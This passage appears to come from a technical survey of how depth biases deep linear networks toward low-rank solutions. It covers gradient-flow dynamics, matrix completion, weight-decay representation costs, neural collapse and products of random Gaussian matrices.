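Gidel and colleagues also prove this order for gradient descent with finite steps, if the steps are small compared with the gaps between neighbouring strengths. They assume that the inputs vary along the same directions that matter for predicting the outputs. They measured how far three image collections depart from this assumption, on a scale from 0 to 1. The departure was about 0.03 for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 0.17 for the larger collection ImageNet. The departure from the older assumption, that inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, was about 0.7 for all three. In their analysis, a single layer does not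 learn in such stages. It learns along each input direction at a speed that depends on how much the inputs vary there, not on how well they predict the output.

For greater depths, *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization* analyses gradient descent with finite steps on a symmetric target, with every layer starting as the same small multiple of the identity matrix. One of its simulations uses two layers and a 200-by-200 target whose nonzero eigenvalues are 10, 5 and 1. The paper measures effective rank as the sum of the singular values divided by the largest, which is cruder than the formula used so far. The product's effective rank starts at 200 because all its singular values are equal. It drops to 1 as the strongest direction outgrows the others, then climbs to plateaus at 1.5 and 1.6, the values for the best approximations of rank two and three. The theorem predicted when each plateau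 would occur.

Practical training adds noise, because stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, find that this noise leaves the order intact. In their six-layer network, both plain and stochastic gradient descent learned five directions from strongest to weakest, and the stochastic version took longer. They also derive how much a direction's strength fluctuates while the network learns it. With error-free training labels, the variance of the fluctuations is proportional to

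$$(\text{target} - s)^2\, s^{\,4-4/N}.$$

The noise is small at the start, when the direction's strength $s$ is small, and vanishes again once the direction is fully learned. It peaks when $s$ reaches half its target in a two-layer network and 60% of its target in a four-layer network. A peak in the noise therefore indicates that the network is about to finish learning a direction, but the noise does not change the direction's final strength. If the labels contain errors, $s$ keeps fluctuating around its target. The derivation assumes balanced and aligned weights, but simulations without these assumptions gave the same pattern.

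### When the order affects the result

If the runs in the table continue, the strengths approach 2 and 1 at every depth, so the order of learning does not affect the final matrix.

There is one exception, in which the network fails to learn the target rather than preferring one solution that fits over another. Suppose every layer starts as the same small multiple of the identity, and the target has eigenvalues 2 and −1. The network's eigenvalues start positive, and with two or more layers an eigenvalue cannot cross zero, because its rate of change is zero there. *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization* proves that training then ends with eigenvalues 2 and 0, which leaves an error that a single-layer network would remove. If one layer starts at a slightly smaller multiple, the network learns the negative eigenvalue too.

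Otherwise, the order affects the final network only if training stops early. Suppose the strong direction in the example is the true signal and the weak one is measurement error. A three-layer network stopped between times 5.1 and 7.9 has learned at least 95% of the signal and less than a tenth of the error. A single-layer network is never in this state, because it learns signal and error in the same proportion throughout. But if the weak direction is also part of the true signal, stopping the three-layer network during that period leaves most of that direction unlearned.

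## Which solution is chosen when many fit

When entries are missing, training stops as soon as the known ones fit, so the order in which a network learns directions can affect where it ends. In 2017, Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent on a product of two full-width matrices, with small enough steps and a start close enough to zero, ends at the fitting solution with the smallest nuclear norm. They proved this only for the special case where the measurements commute. If it were true in general, training a two-layer linear network would amount to solving a well-understood convex problem.

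### Nuclear norm or rank

Perhaps deeper networks minimize some other quantity that is closer to rank. Arora and colleagues considered the obvious candidates, the Schatten quasi-norms, which rank matrices by the sum

$$\sum_r \sigma_r^{\,p}, \qquad 0 < p \le 1 .$$

At $p = 1$ this is the nuclear norm, and as $p$ approaches 0 it approaches the rank. The 2017 proof can be extended to every depth. In the special case, deep networks also end at the smallest nuclear norm, even where a lower $p$ would favour a different solution. This rules out the idea that each added layer lowers $p$.

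The two-by-two table with ones on its diagonal shows the conflict. If every layer starts as the same small multiple of the identity, the off-diagonal entries stay at zero at any depth, and training ends at the identity. For $p = 1/2$, the sum is 2 for the identity, 1.93 for the completion with 0.5 in both gaps, and 1.41 for the all-ones matrix, so a procedure that minimized the sum would not stop at the identity.

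Arora and colleagues found evidence against the conjecture when they compared the networks from their 100-by-100 experiments with the minimum-nuclear-norm solution. The networks' starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.001. When few entries were known, even the two-layer networks found solutions with a larger nuclear norm but a lower effective rank, and they recovered the missing entries better. The differences were greater with three layers, and four layers gave the same results as three.

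Dividing the starting weights by two or four lowered the rank that the two-layer networks reached, but had no visible effect on the deeper networks. Arora and colleagues thought two-layer networks might eventually match three-layer ones, but only with starting weights far smaller than practitioners use.

Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, report a similar gap when each measurement is a random weighted sum of all the entries. A 20-by-20 matrix of rank 2 has 76 degrees of freedom. Networks with three and four layers recovered such matrices from only slightly more than 76 measurements, while two-layer networks needed considerably more. Recovery from random measurements has been proven for two-layer networks, but the proofs require a number of measurements that grows with the square of the rank. Nobody has extended these proofs to three or more layers.

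### A table in which every norm grows

Razin and Cohen found a case in which minimizing a norm and lowering the rank lead in opposite directions. It is a two-by-two table with three known entries:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its determinant is −1 for every $x$, so every exact solution has rank 2, but some are closer to rank 1 than others. At $x = 0$ both singular values are 1 and the effective rank is 2. At $x = 10$ the singular values are 10.1 and 0.1, and the effective rank is 1.06. The nuclear norm is $\sqrt{x^2+4}$, so minimizing it gives $x = 0$, as does minimizing the Frobenius norm. Minimizing the effective rank instead means making $x$ as large as possible.

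Gradient flow often does the latter. With two or more balanced layers, a singular value cannot reach zero in finite time, so the determinant of the product matrix keeps its initial sign. About half of all random starts have a positive determinant, and from these the determinant stays positive throughout training, even though the solutions have a negative one. The product of the top-left and bottom-right entries must therefore stay larger than the product of the other two, which approaches 1. When the bottom-right entry has fallen to 0.01, the top-left entry must be about 100 or more. As the error goes to zero, the top-left entry grows without limit.

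*Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) gives the general result that, with probability at least one half, every norm and quasi-norm goes to infinity while the matrix approaches the lowest possible rank. This rules out any explanation based on minimizing a norm. But the result holds equally for two layers and for ten, and at any initialization scale, so it does not show that extra depth strengthens the preference for low rank.

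### Greedy low-rank learning

Li and colleagues replaced the norm with a procedure. Near zero, the network's output is so small that the errors hardly change, and the pull of the loss on the product matrix is constant. Call that pull $Q$. In matrix completion it is the table of known entries with zeros in the gaps. For a symmetric two-layer factorization $W = UU^\top$, gradient flow then gives

$$U(t) = e^{tQ}\, U(0),$$

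so the strongest direction of $Q$ outgrows all the others exponentially. If the start is small enough, the network is almost exactly of rank one by the time its output is large enough to change the errors.

From there training passes from saddle to saddle, much as it does when every entry is known, but it stops at the first rank at which it fits the known entries. Li and colleagues formalised this as an algorithm, Greedy Low-Rank Learning, which raises the permitted rank by one whenever training gets stuck. In a test on a 20-by-20 matrix of rank 3 with 30% of its entries known, gradient descent followed the algorithm's path more closely when the starting weights were smaller.

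The equivalence requires the strongest direction to be strictly stronger than the next, both at zero and at every later point where training gets stuck. Each of these points must also be a local minimum among matrices of the permitted rank. For the step from rank one to rank two and for later steps, Li and colleagues also assume that gradient flow approaches the point from a suitable side. They prove the first phase without that assumption.

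The first phase is enough to refute the 2017 conjecture. Li and colleagues construct a symmetric table in which question marks stand for missing entries:

$$\begin{pmatrix} ? & ? & 1 & 100 \\ ? & ? & 100 & ? \\ 1 & 100 & ? & ? \\ 100 & ? & ? & ? \end{pmatrix}$$

A rank-2 matrix attains the smallest possible nuclear norm, 400. A rank-one completion also exists, with a nuclear norm of 20,002. In the limit of infinitely small initial weights, gradient flow ends at the rank-one matrix, although its nuclear norm is about 50 times as large. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 theory text, accordingly describes the conjecture as false in full generality, but notes that low-rank recovery results hold under stronger assumptions about the measurements.

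A network may have to start with extremely small strengths to get close to that limit. In this table the strongest direction of $Q$ has a pull of 100.5 and the next one 99.5, so the first outgrows the second slowly. Suppose both directions start with equal strength, and we want the first to be 100 times as strong as the second when the first reaches strength 100. By the growth law, a two-layer network would have to start with strengths of about $10^{-199}$, which nobody would use in practice. A three-layer network could start at about $2 \times 10^{-6}$.

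In a two-layer network, components grow exponentially, so a one percent difference in pull matters only after a very long period of growth. With three layers, the component with the stronger pull becomes large while the other is still at a fixed multiple of its starting strength. This explains why Li and colleagues found a weaker dependence on starting scale at depth 3 and above. Their proof for three or more layers covers only the early part of training and requires each layer to start as a small multiple of the identity.

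### Two known entries on a diagonal

Two-layer and three-layer networks differ more clearly on the table with ones on its diagonal and two gaps. A single layer that starts from zero leaves both gaps at zero, which gives the identity matrix.

In a two-layer network of width $k$, call the rows of the second layer $a_1$ and $a_2$ and the columns of the first layer $b_1$ and $b_2$. Each entry of the product is then $w_{ij} = a_i \cdot b_j$. The first known entry involves only $a_1$ and $b_1$, the second only $a_2$ and $b_2$. Under gradient flow,

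$$\frac{da_1}{dt} = (1 - a_1\!\cdot b_1)\, b_1, \qquad \frac{db_1}{dt} = (1 - a_1\!\cdot b_1)\, a_1 .$$

Adding the two equations shows that $a_1 + b_1$ gets longer without turning. Subtracting them shows that $a_1 - b_1$ gets shorter without turning. From a tiny start, the difference becomes negligible, and both vectors end up as the same unit vector, which points where $a_1 + b_1$ pointed at the beginning. The same happens to $a_2$ and $b_2$. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two resulting directions, the network ends at

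$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \cos\theta \\ \cos\theta & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with singular values $1 + |\cos\theta|$ and $1 - |\cos\theta|$.

The random starting weights fix this angle, and training does not change it. The matrix has rank 1 only if the two directions are parallel. With a hidden layer of width 2, $|\cos\theta|$ exceeds 0.99 in about 9% of starts. With width 100 it is typically around 0.1, so the result lies close to the identity. Smaller starting weights do not bring the matrix closer to rank 1, because shrinking two vectors does not change the angle between them.

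All these matrices have nuclear norm 2, the smallest possible, so the 2017 conjecture is correct for this table, but it doesn't determine which of the tied solutions training will reach. *Depth Without the Magic* (2021) describes moving the missing entries as making a preference for low rank possible. This example shows that moving them is not sufficient to produce that preference, because training with two layers moves them to an essentially random value.

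### What a middle layer adds

With three layers, both known entries pass through every weight of the middle matrix. Shin and Yun (2026), in *Implicit Bias and Loss of Plasticity in Matrix Completion*, identify this sharing as the source of the difference. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the rows of the last layer and $c_1$ and $c_2$ the columns of the first. The gradient of each known entry is a direction in the space of weights, and the overlap between the two gradients is

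$$\langle \nabla w_{11}, \nabla w_{22} \rangle = (r_1 \cdot r_2)(c_1 \cdot c_2).$$

If the overlap is not zero, a step that corrects one entry also changes the other. In a two-layer network the overlap is always zero for this table, because the two entries share no weights.

Shin and Yun call the dynamics decoupled if the known entries can be divided into groups whose gradients never overlap, and coupled otherwise. They prove that the dynamics are coupled with probability 1, whichever entries are known, if the network has three or more layers and its starting weights are drawn at random from any continuous distribution. The exceptions are special starting weights, such as those that make each layer a multiple of the identity. In that case $r_1$ and $r_2$ start perpendicular and stay so, and the network ends at the identity whatever its depth.

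To calculate where coupled training ends, Shin and Yun start every layer with $\alpha$ on the diagonal and the smaller value $\alpha/m$ everywhere else. The starts are matched by $\alpha^N$, which sets the rough size of the initial product. For the two-by-two table with $m = 10$, their equations give the following singular values.

| Depth $N$ | Final singular values, $\alpha^N = 10^{-3}$ | Final singular values, $\alpha^N = 10^{-6}$ |
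|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000, 1.000 | 1.000, 1.000 |
| 2 | 1.198, 0.802 | 1.198, 0.802 |
| 3 | 1.955, 0.045 | 2.000, 0.0001 |
| 4 | 1.995, 0.005 | 2.000, 0.000006 |

The growth law explains these numbers. The product matrix has two fixed directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), which contribute equally to the diagonal, so the loss gradient is the same for both. The direction (1, 1) starts a little stronger. In a single layer, both gain the same amount. In a two-layer network, both grow by the same percentage, so their ratio stays at its initial value of 1.49. With three or more layers, the stronger direction grows by a larger percentage, and its lead widens until it supplies nearly all of the two known entries. The two unknown entries then come out close to 1, and the product approaches the all-ones matrix.

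Shin and Yun prove this for larger tables in which the known entries form square blocks along the diagonal and all have the same positive value. With two layers, the result has as many nonzero singular values as there are blocks, for any starting size. With three or more layers and a finite $m$, the result approaches rank one as $\alpha$ goes to zero, although the other singular values are small rather than zero at any fixed $\alpha$. Within this family of starts, convergence to rank one therefore requires coupling.

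Two layers can be enough for coupling. If the two known entries of a two-by-two table are in the same column, both depend on $b_1$. Shin and Yun prove that $a_1$ and $a_2$ then line up with $b_1$ if the second layer starts small enough, which makes the product nearly rank one. More generally, each known entry can be treated as a link between its row and its column. Two-layer dynamics are typically coupled if these links form one connected network, and decoupled if they form separate pieces. With a third layer, coupling no longer depends on which entries are known.

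### Why greedy learning fails on this table

In the two-layer result, training usually ends at rank two, even though a rank-one solution exists and the start is as small as we like. This is consistent with greedy low-rank learning, because the conditions of the theorem do not hold here. The greedy procedure follows the strongest direction, but at zero the pull $Q$ is the identity matrix, so its two directions are equally strong and neither outgrows the other.

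Making the diagonal entries unequal breaks the tie without rescuing the result. Suppose that they are 2 and 1. The strongest direction is now unique, and a two-layer network first learns the 2 while the other diagonal entry stays near zero. However, this sticking point is not a local minimum among rank-one matrices. The rank-one matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & \sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon \\ \sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon & \varepsilon^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

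is right beside it for small $\varepsilon$ and fits the second known entry slightly better. The condition for the next phase therefore fails. The equations for $a_i$ and $b_i$ still separate, and the missing entries end at $\sqrt{2}\cos\theta$, again with an angle left over from the random start.

In the four-by-four counterexample, by contrast, the known entries of size 1 link two pieces that would otherwise be separate, each containing a pair of mirrored 100s. This link makes one of the two strongest directions one percent stronger than the other. Without it, they would be equally strong.

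### How far the result extends

Menon pointed out in 2024 that nobody had proved that deep factorizations reach low rank even on the two-by-two diagonal table. Shin and Yun settle the question for their family of starting weights, but for random starting weights the only evidence is from simulations. They trained networks on every essentially different pattern of known entries in a three-by-three table, 17 connected and 6 disconnected. Networks of depth 3 and 4 ended at a lower effective rank than those of depth 2, and the gap was much larger for the disconnected patterns. The same difference appeared on a five-by-five diagonal table with random starting weights, both with stochastic gradient descent and with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight.

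Cohen and colleagues had found the effect in 20-by-20 tables where only the diagonal entries were known. The possible completions range from rank 1 to rank 20, and even three-layer networks mostly ended near rank 1. In these tables a low-rank completion is no more correct than a high-rank one, so the simulations measure the preference itself, unlike the recovery experiments.

### When more entries arrive later

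The final matrix can also depend on the order in which the entries become available. Shin and Yun took a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5, trained networks on 2,000 of its entries until the error was very small, then added 1,000 more and continued training. Two-layer networks trained this way ended with a higher rank and a larger error than those that had all 3,000 entries from the start. This is an example of loss of plasticity, a reduced ability to learn from new data. Deeper networks largely avoided it because they had already reached a low rank on the first 2,000 entries.

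In a two-by-two version, a two-layer network first trains on the diagonal alone, starting from a small multiple of the identity, until both layers equal the identity matrix. Training then adds the top-right entry, which is 0.1. If the true matrix has rank one, the bottom-left entry must be 10, but Shin and Yun prove that the network gives it a negative value. The weights are already large and the new error is small, so a slight adjustment removes the error. This is the lazy regime, in which training settles at a nearby solution, here one that still clearly has rank two.

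If the network had started near zero with all three entries known, the connected entries would have coupled its dynamics and led it to a solution close to rank one. Both cases end with the same data and differ only in how training got there, so this is a small, fully worked example of path dependence.

It is less clear whether depth generally protects against loss of plasticity. Kleinman and colleagues reported in 2024 that the loss became worse with depth in matrix completion. Shin and Yun attribute the disagreement with their own results to the stopping rule. Kleinman and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps, while Shin and Yun trained until the error fell below a threshold. Deep networks that start near zero spend a long time on plateaus, so a fixed number of steps may end their training too early.

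### Noise in the known entries

Real measurements contain errors, and exact theorems about perfect tables could in principle break down at the slightest disturbance. Wang and Chou (2026), in *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization*, show that the temporary low-rank phases survive. They study a fully known symmetric target with random noise added, and start each layer as a small multiple of the identity. During the phase in which the network has learned the $r$ strongest directions, its effective rank stays close to that of the best rank-$r$ approximation of the clean target. The extra error from noise is at most $2r$ times the size of the noise divided by the largest eigenvalue. (Effective rank here is again the sum of the singular values divided by the largest.)

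In their simulations with eigenvalues 10, 5 and 1, more noise made the network leave the rank-two plateau earlier. Increasing the step size had a larger effect, with clear plateaus at 0.005 and none at 0.1.

The evidence on how noise affects the final solution when entries are missing is again experimental. Shin and Yun added random errors with standard deviations of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 to the diagonal of a five-by-five table of ones. Two-layer networks still ended at a high rank almost regardless of the starting scale, and deeper networks still ended at a lower rank.

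## Why low-rank matrices need less weight in deep networks

A network trained on squared error without a penalty reaches a low-rank matrix only from suitable starting weights. Weight decay adds a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Depth changes how large that sum must be for the network to represent a given matrix, and we can calculate this effect without training a network.

Suppose three weights in a row must multiply to 8. The squares of 8, 1 and 1 sum to 66, while those of 2, 2 and 2 sum to 12. An equal split always gives the smallest sum of squares, because the average of several positive numbers is never smaller than their geometric mean. For $N$ weights with product $\sigma$, that smallest sum is $N\sigma^{2/N}$.

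The same formula holds for matrices, with one term for each singular value. Dai, Karzand and Srebro (2021), in *Representation Costs of Linear Neural Networks*, define the representation cost of a function as the smallest total squared weight with which a network can compute it. For a linear network with fully connected and wide enough layers, they prove that

$$\min_{W_N\cdots W_1 = W}\ \sum_{j=1}^N \|W_j\|_F^2 \;=\; N\sum_r \sigma_r^{2/N}.$$

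The network reaches this value when each direction of $W$ has its own unit in every hidden layer and each layer multiplies that direction by $\sigma_r^{1/N}$. The squared Frobenius norm of each layer is then $\sum_r \sigma_r^{2/N}$, so the total over all $N$ layers is $N\sum_r \sigma_r^{2/N}$.

It remains to show that no cleverer arrangement is cheaper. Alfred Horn proved in 1950 an inequality that bounds the singular values of a product by those of its factors. With each layer's singular values in decreasing order, it gives the first step below, and the comparison of means gives the second:

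$$\sum_r \sigma_r(W)^{2/N} \;\le\; \sum_r \prod_j \sigma_r(W_j)^{2/N} \;\le\; \sum_r \frac1N\sum_j \sigma_r(W_j)^2 \;=\; \frac1N \sum_j \|W_j\|_F^2 .$$

The sum on the left is a Schatten sum with $p = 2/N$. Arora and colleagues ruled out such sums as a general account of training without a penalty, but with weight decay, each added layer does lower $p$. Ongie and Parhi (2026) explain in *Representation Costs in Data Science* that the penalty per layer is the sum of the singular values at depth 2. At greater depths it is non-convex, and it approaches the rank as depth grows. A direction of strength 100 adds 10,000 to the penalty at depth 1, but 2.5 per layer at depth 10. A direction of strength 0.01 adds 0.0001 at depth 1 and 0.4 per layer at depth 10. In a very deep network, every direction adds about 1 per layer, however strong or weak it is.

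### The cost of the identity and of the all-ones matrix

In the two-by-two table with ones on its diagonal, the identity has singular values 1 and 1, and the all-ones matrix has 2 and 0. The formula gives these costs:

| Depth | Identity | All-ones matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.76 |
| 4 | 8 | 5.66 |

At depth 3, the all-ones matrix needs only one unit in each hidden layer. Two weights of 0.89 add the inputs, one weight of 1.26 passes the sum on, and two weights of 0.89 copy it to the outputs. The identity must keep its two inputs separate, which takes two weights of 1 in every layer. An extra layer therefore adds 2 to the sum of squared weights for the identity, but only about 1 for the all-ones matrix.

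At depth 3 or more, the all-ones matrix needs less weight than every other completion except the one with −1 in both gaps, which needs the same amount. Every completion of this table has a nuclear norm of at least 2, and for $p < 1$ the sum of $\sigma_r^p$ is at least the nuclear norm to the power $p$, with equality only at rank one. The other rank-one completions need more weight because, at finite depth, the weight needed depends on the size of the singular values as well as the rank.

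Size can also outweigh rank. Consider this table with one missing entry:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 0.25 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix has rank one only if $x = 4$. At depth 3, the squared weights needed for that completion sum to at least 7.9, compared with 5.9 for a rank-two completion with $x$ near 0.55. The rank-one completion has the smallest sum only once the network reaches depth 5. Weight decay and depth together favour low rank, but how deep the network has to be depends on the data.

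The layers also have to be fully connected, and the network needs more than one output. With a single output, $W$ is one row and has only one singular value, so depth does not change which solution needs the least weight. Suppose the only training example has inputs 1 and 1 and output 2. A network could add the two inputs, or double the first and ignore the second. In fully connected networks, adding them takes less weight at every depth. Dai and colleagues show that the amounts are different in diagonal networks, where the inputs stay separate until the last layer. At depth 3, the smallest sum of squared weights is then 6 for adding the inputs and 4.76 for doubling one, so weight decay favours functions that use few inputs. In convolutional networks, which slide the same filter across the input, it favours functions with few frequencies if the filter is as wide as the input. All these networks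 can compute the same single-output linear functions, but weight decay favours a different kind of function in each.

### One-way jumps to lower rank

Training may not find the solution with the lowest penalized loss. At depth 2 it generally does, because every local minimum of that loss is global and gradient descent from a random start almost surely avoids the saddles. Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in $L_2$-regularized linear DNNs*, show that deeper networks can have several local minima with different ranks, so gradient descent may settle in one whose rank is higher than fitting the data requires.

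The growth law helps to explain this. If each layer multiplies a direction by $a$ and the loss pulls on it with strength $g$, weight decay adds a second term:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = a^{N-1} g - 2\lambda a .$$

With two layers, both terms are proportional to $a$, so a direction grows whenever $g$ exceeds $2\lambda$, however weak it is. With three or more, the first term vanishes faster than the second as $a$ shrinks. A direction then dies out if its strength in the whole network is below

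$$\left(\frac{2\lambda}{g}\right)^{N/(N-2)} .$$

For $g = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, this threshold is 0.000008 at depth 3 and 0.0004 at depth 4, and it approaches 0.02 as depth grows. The zero matrix is therefore always a local minimum in these networks. If the starting weights are small enough to produce low rank without a penalty, adding a penalty may prevent the network from learning anything.

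Wang and Jacot study stochastic gradient descent (SGD) that draws one known entry at random for each step. By chance, it may draw entries from only a few columns for a long time. Meanwhile, weight decay shrinks the weights used only for the other columns, and if they shrink far enough, they do not recover. Wang and Jacot prove that when the weight decay and step size are small enough, SGD always has some chance of moving to a lower rank and no chance of returning.

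They tested this on the table above with three-layer networks of width 100. For small values of the known off-diagonal entry, ordinary gradient descent almost always ended at rank two. With a large penalty and large steps, SGD jumped to rank one after about 2,000 steps. They copied the network at various times during this run and finished training each copy with a small penalty and small steps. Copies made before the jump filled in the wrong number, while those made after it filled in the right one. At depth 3, the rank-one completion is not the exact fit that needs the least weight, so the formula for the weight needed would not have predicted this outcome.

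Depth made the jumps more likely. When Wang and Jacot replaced 0.25 with 0.1, so that the missing entry had to be 10, none of five three-layer networks jumped in the first 5,000 steps, but all five four-layer networks did. This is expected from the threshold, since a direction in a deeper network does not have to become as weak before it dies out.

However, these jumps are a doubtful guide to ordinary training. Wang and Jacot say the average wait for one can be "absurdly large". Their proof also assumes that SGD may draw the same entry many times in a row, whereas in practice people shuffle the data and use every example once per pass. And the jumps don't stop at the right rank, so if the true matrix has rank 3, SGD that runs for long enough will fall to rank 1 and no longer fit the data.

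The amount of weight decay matters in nonlinear networks too. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) reports results for networks trained on the SGEMM dataset with four weight decay settings, from 0 to 0.001. Only the highest setting aligned each layer's weights with the features they act on, an alignment the paper links to low-rank weights.

### Classification without a penalty

The size of the weights also matters in classifiers trained without weight decay. A classifier gives each class a score, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that these scores assign to the correct class. Once the correct class has the highest score on every training example, multiplying all the scores by a larger number lowers the loss further. The loss would reach zero only at infinite scores, so the weights keep growing, and the outcome of training is the direction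 in which they grow.

Vardi describes this direction for a large class of networks that includes deep linear ones. Once the loss is low enough, gradient flow approaches a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising the total squared weight while giving every training example a margin of at least 1. The margin is the gap between the correct score and the highest wrong one. Such a direction need not be a true minimum, or even a local one, and the approach can be extremely slow. But the quantity being minimised in this problem is the representation cost, even though the loss contains no explicit penalty on it.

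In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis use this to study neural collapse, a pattern researchers often find in classifiers after long training. The features of all examples in a class converge to a single point, and the points for different classes end up equally far from one another. With $K$ classes, the matrix of scores then has rank $K-1$ and equal nonzero singular values. The features in their linear model are freely adjustable and count here as the first of its $N$ layers.

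A lower-rank alternative puts the classes in pairs. Each pair shares a direction, with one class at each end, so ten classes need five directions instead of nine. With one example per class, the smallest total squared weight that gives margins of at least 1 is $N(K-1)$ for neural collapse and $N\tfrac{K}{2}\,2^{2/N}$ for the paired arrangement.

| Depth | 4 classes, collapse | 4 classes, paired | 10 classes, collapse | 10 classes, paired |
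|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 18 | 20 |
| 3 | 9 | 9.5 | 27 | 23.8 |
| 4 | 12 | 11.3 | 36 | 28.3 |

Neural collapse is the unique optimum at depth 2. Garrod and colleagues prove that it is no longer globally optimal at depth 3 with six or more classes, or at depth 4 and above with four or more. It remains a local optimum in deeper networks, so training can still end there.

Low-rank matrices preserve more of their size when multiplied together. Suppose a network has ten classes and four layers, and each layer has a total squared weight of 1. Under neural collapse, each layer spreads this weight over nine directions and multiplies each of them by 1/3, so after four layers each direction has a strength of 1/81. The paired arrangement has only five directions, so each layer multiplies them by about 0.45, and after four layers each has a strength of 1/25. This advantage grows exponentially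 with depth.

In the limit of infinite depth, the optimum has rank two, at least among symmetric arrangements in which all classes have features of equal length. The classes are then evenly spaced around a circle, so ten classes are 36 degrees apart. A network would normally have to use such an arrangement only if one of its layers had just two units. Garrod and colleagues trained networks with ten weight matrices above the features, and those that reached rank two had this even spacing.

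To measure the effect of depth, they trained networks of width 100 on ten classes with five examples each, using five random starts per depth. The average effective rank of the scores at the end of training fell as depth increased, but it could differ widely between runs at the same depth. With three weight matrices above the features, one run ended close to neural collapse, with an effective rank of 8.9, while another had an effective rank of 4.3.

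The difference between such runs arises early in training. The singular values of the scores follow the growth law with the same exponent, $2 - 2/N$, so in networks of depth 3 or more the stronger directions outgrow the weaker ones while the scores are still small. Garrod and colleagues show this exactly for specially structured starting weights. With 16 classes, the average effective rank at the end of these runs fell from 15 at depth 2 to about 4 in the deepest networks, which is the lowest rank that can fit the data from such starting weights.

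Greater width weakens the bias toward low rank. In a very wide network with small random weights, all the directions of neural collapse begin to grow at nearly the same rate, so depth has little initial difference to amplify. By the time the scores are large, neural collapse has become stable, and the network can stay there. In the experiments, wider networks ended at a higher effective rank. This may partly explain why neural collapse is so common in practice, even though depth makes it need more weight than the alternatives.

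### Lower loss with smaller normalized margins

In matrix completion, low rank helped because the experimenters chose a low-rank matrix for the network to recover. In classification, low rank can make the result worse. With ten classes and four layers, each with squared weight 1, the smallest margin is 1/50 for the paired arrangement and 1/81 for neural collapse. The paired network therefore reaches a lower training loss when the weights of both networks grow equally.

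But the paired arrangement has the larger margin only because its scores are larger overall. If we divide each matrix of scores by its Frobenius norm, the smallest margin is 0.22 for the paired arrangement and 0.33 for neural collapse. Garrod and colleagues describe this as trading discrimination for confidence, because the low-rank network assigns higher probabilities to the correct training labels but separates the classes less well relative to the size of its scores. They expect such solutions to overfit more, but their model has no test data, so they can't check this.

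They therefore also trained ResNet-20, a standard image classifier, without weight decay, replacing its last layer with a nonlinear head of one to eight layers. Deeper heads gave a lower effective rank on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the effect was stronger on MNIST. Among 45 MNIST models with heads of different depths and widths, those with lower effective rank generally did worse on new images, although the relationship was loose.

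## What random weights prefer before any training

Weight decay favours low rank through the loss, and gradient flow favours it through the way weights grow. A network could also favour low rank before training, if low rank is common among random weights. That would be a simplicity prior in the strict sense. In linear networks, the strength of this prior depends on depth relative to width, so it is strong in deep, narrow networks and very weak in wide, shallow ones.

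### Why long products approach rank one

Suppose every layer is a $k \times k$ matrix whose entries are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. Whatever direction a vector points in, the next layer turns it into a vector of $k$ independent Gaussian components. Each layer therefore multiplies the vector's length by a random factor that is independent of the earlier ones. Over many layers, the logarithm of the length changes at a steady average rate, and the logarithm of the largest singular value of the layers' product changes at the same rate.

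The growth rate of the second singular value follows from how the area of a square changes. In a long product, the area changes at the combined rate of the two largest singular values. Each layer turns the two sides of the square into two independent Gaussian vectors. The new area is the length of the first vector times the distance from the tip of the second to the line through the first. Only $k-1$ random components contribute to that distance, because the component along the line adds no area. The second singular value therefore grows as if each layer had one dimension fewer, and the third as if it had two fewer.

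These average rates are called Lyapunov exponents. Kargin (2013), in *On the largest Lyapunov exponent for products of Gaussian matrices*, gives a formula for them that Newman had derived:

$$\mu_i = \tfrac12\Big[\ln(2s^2) + \psi\Big(\frac{k-i+1}{2}\Big)\Big].$$

Here $s^2$ is the variance of the entries and $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The gap between the first two exponents is

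$$\mu_1 - \mu_2 = \tfrac12\Big[\psi\Big(\frac{k}{2}\Big) - \psi\Big(\frac{k-1}{2}\Big)\Big] \approx \frac{1}{2k}.$$

For 2-by-2 matrices, $\psi(1) - \psi(\tfrac12) = 2\ln 2$, so the gap is exactly $\ln 2$. Each further layer typically halves the ratio of the second singular value to the first, and ten more layers make it about a thousand times smaller. Wider layers need far more depth:

| Width | Gap per layer | Typical change in the ratio per layer | Layers for a tenfold change |
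|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | −50% | 3.3 |
| 5 | 0.140 | −13% | 16 |
| 10 | 0.059 | −6% | 39 |
| 32 | 0.016 | −1.6% | 140 |
| 100 | 0.005 | −0.5% | 450 |

The variance $s^2$ cancels out of the gap, so smaller random weights do not bring the product closer to rank one. Under gradient flow, by contrast, the preference for low rank often depends on small initial weights.

### Depth relative to width

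The exponents describe infinitely long products, but the same ratio determines what happens at finite depth. *Non-asymptotic Results for Singular Values of Gaussian Matrix Products* (Hanin and Paouris, 2020) proves that once the depth $N$ is much larger than $k \ln k$, the largest singular value very probably exceeds the second by a factor of at least $e^{cN/k}$, for some constant $c$. *Lyapunov exponent, universality and phase transition for products of random matrices* (Liu, Wang and Wang, 2018) finds three regimes for matrices with complex Gaussian entries as depth and width both grow. If the width grows faster, neighbouring singular values are spaced as in a single random matrix. If the depth grows faster, the logarithms of the largest singular values behave like independent Gaussian variables. If the ratio of depth to width stays fixed, the statistics fall between these two cases and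 depend on the ratio.

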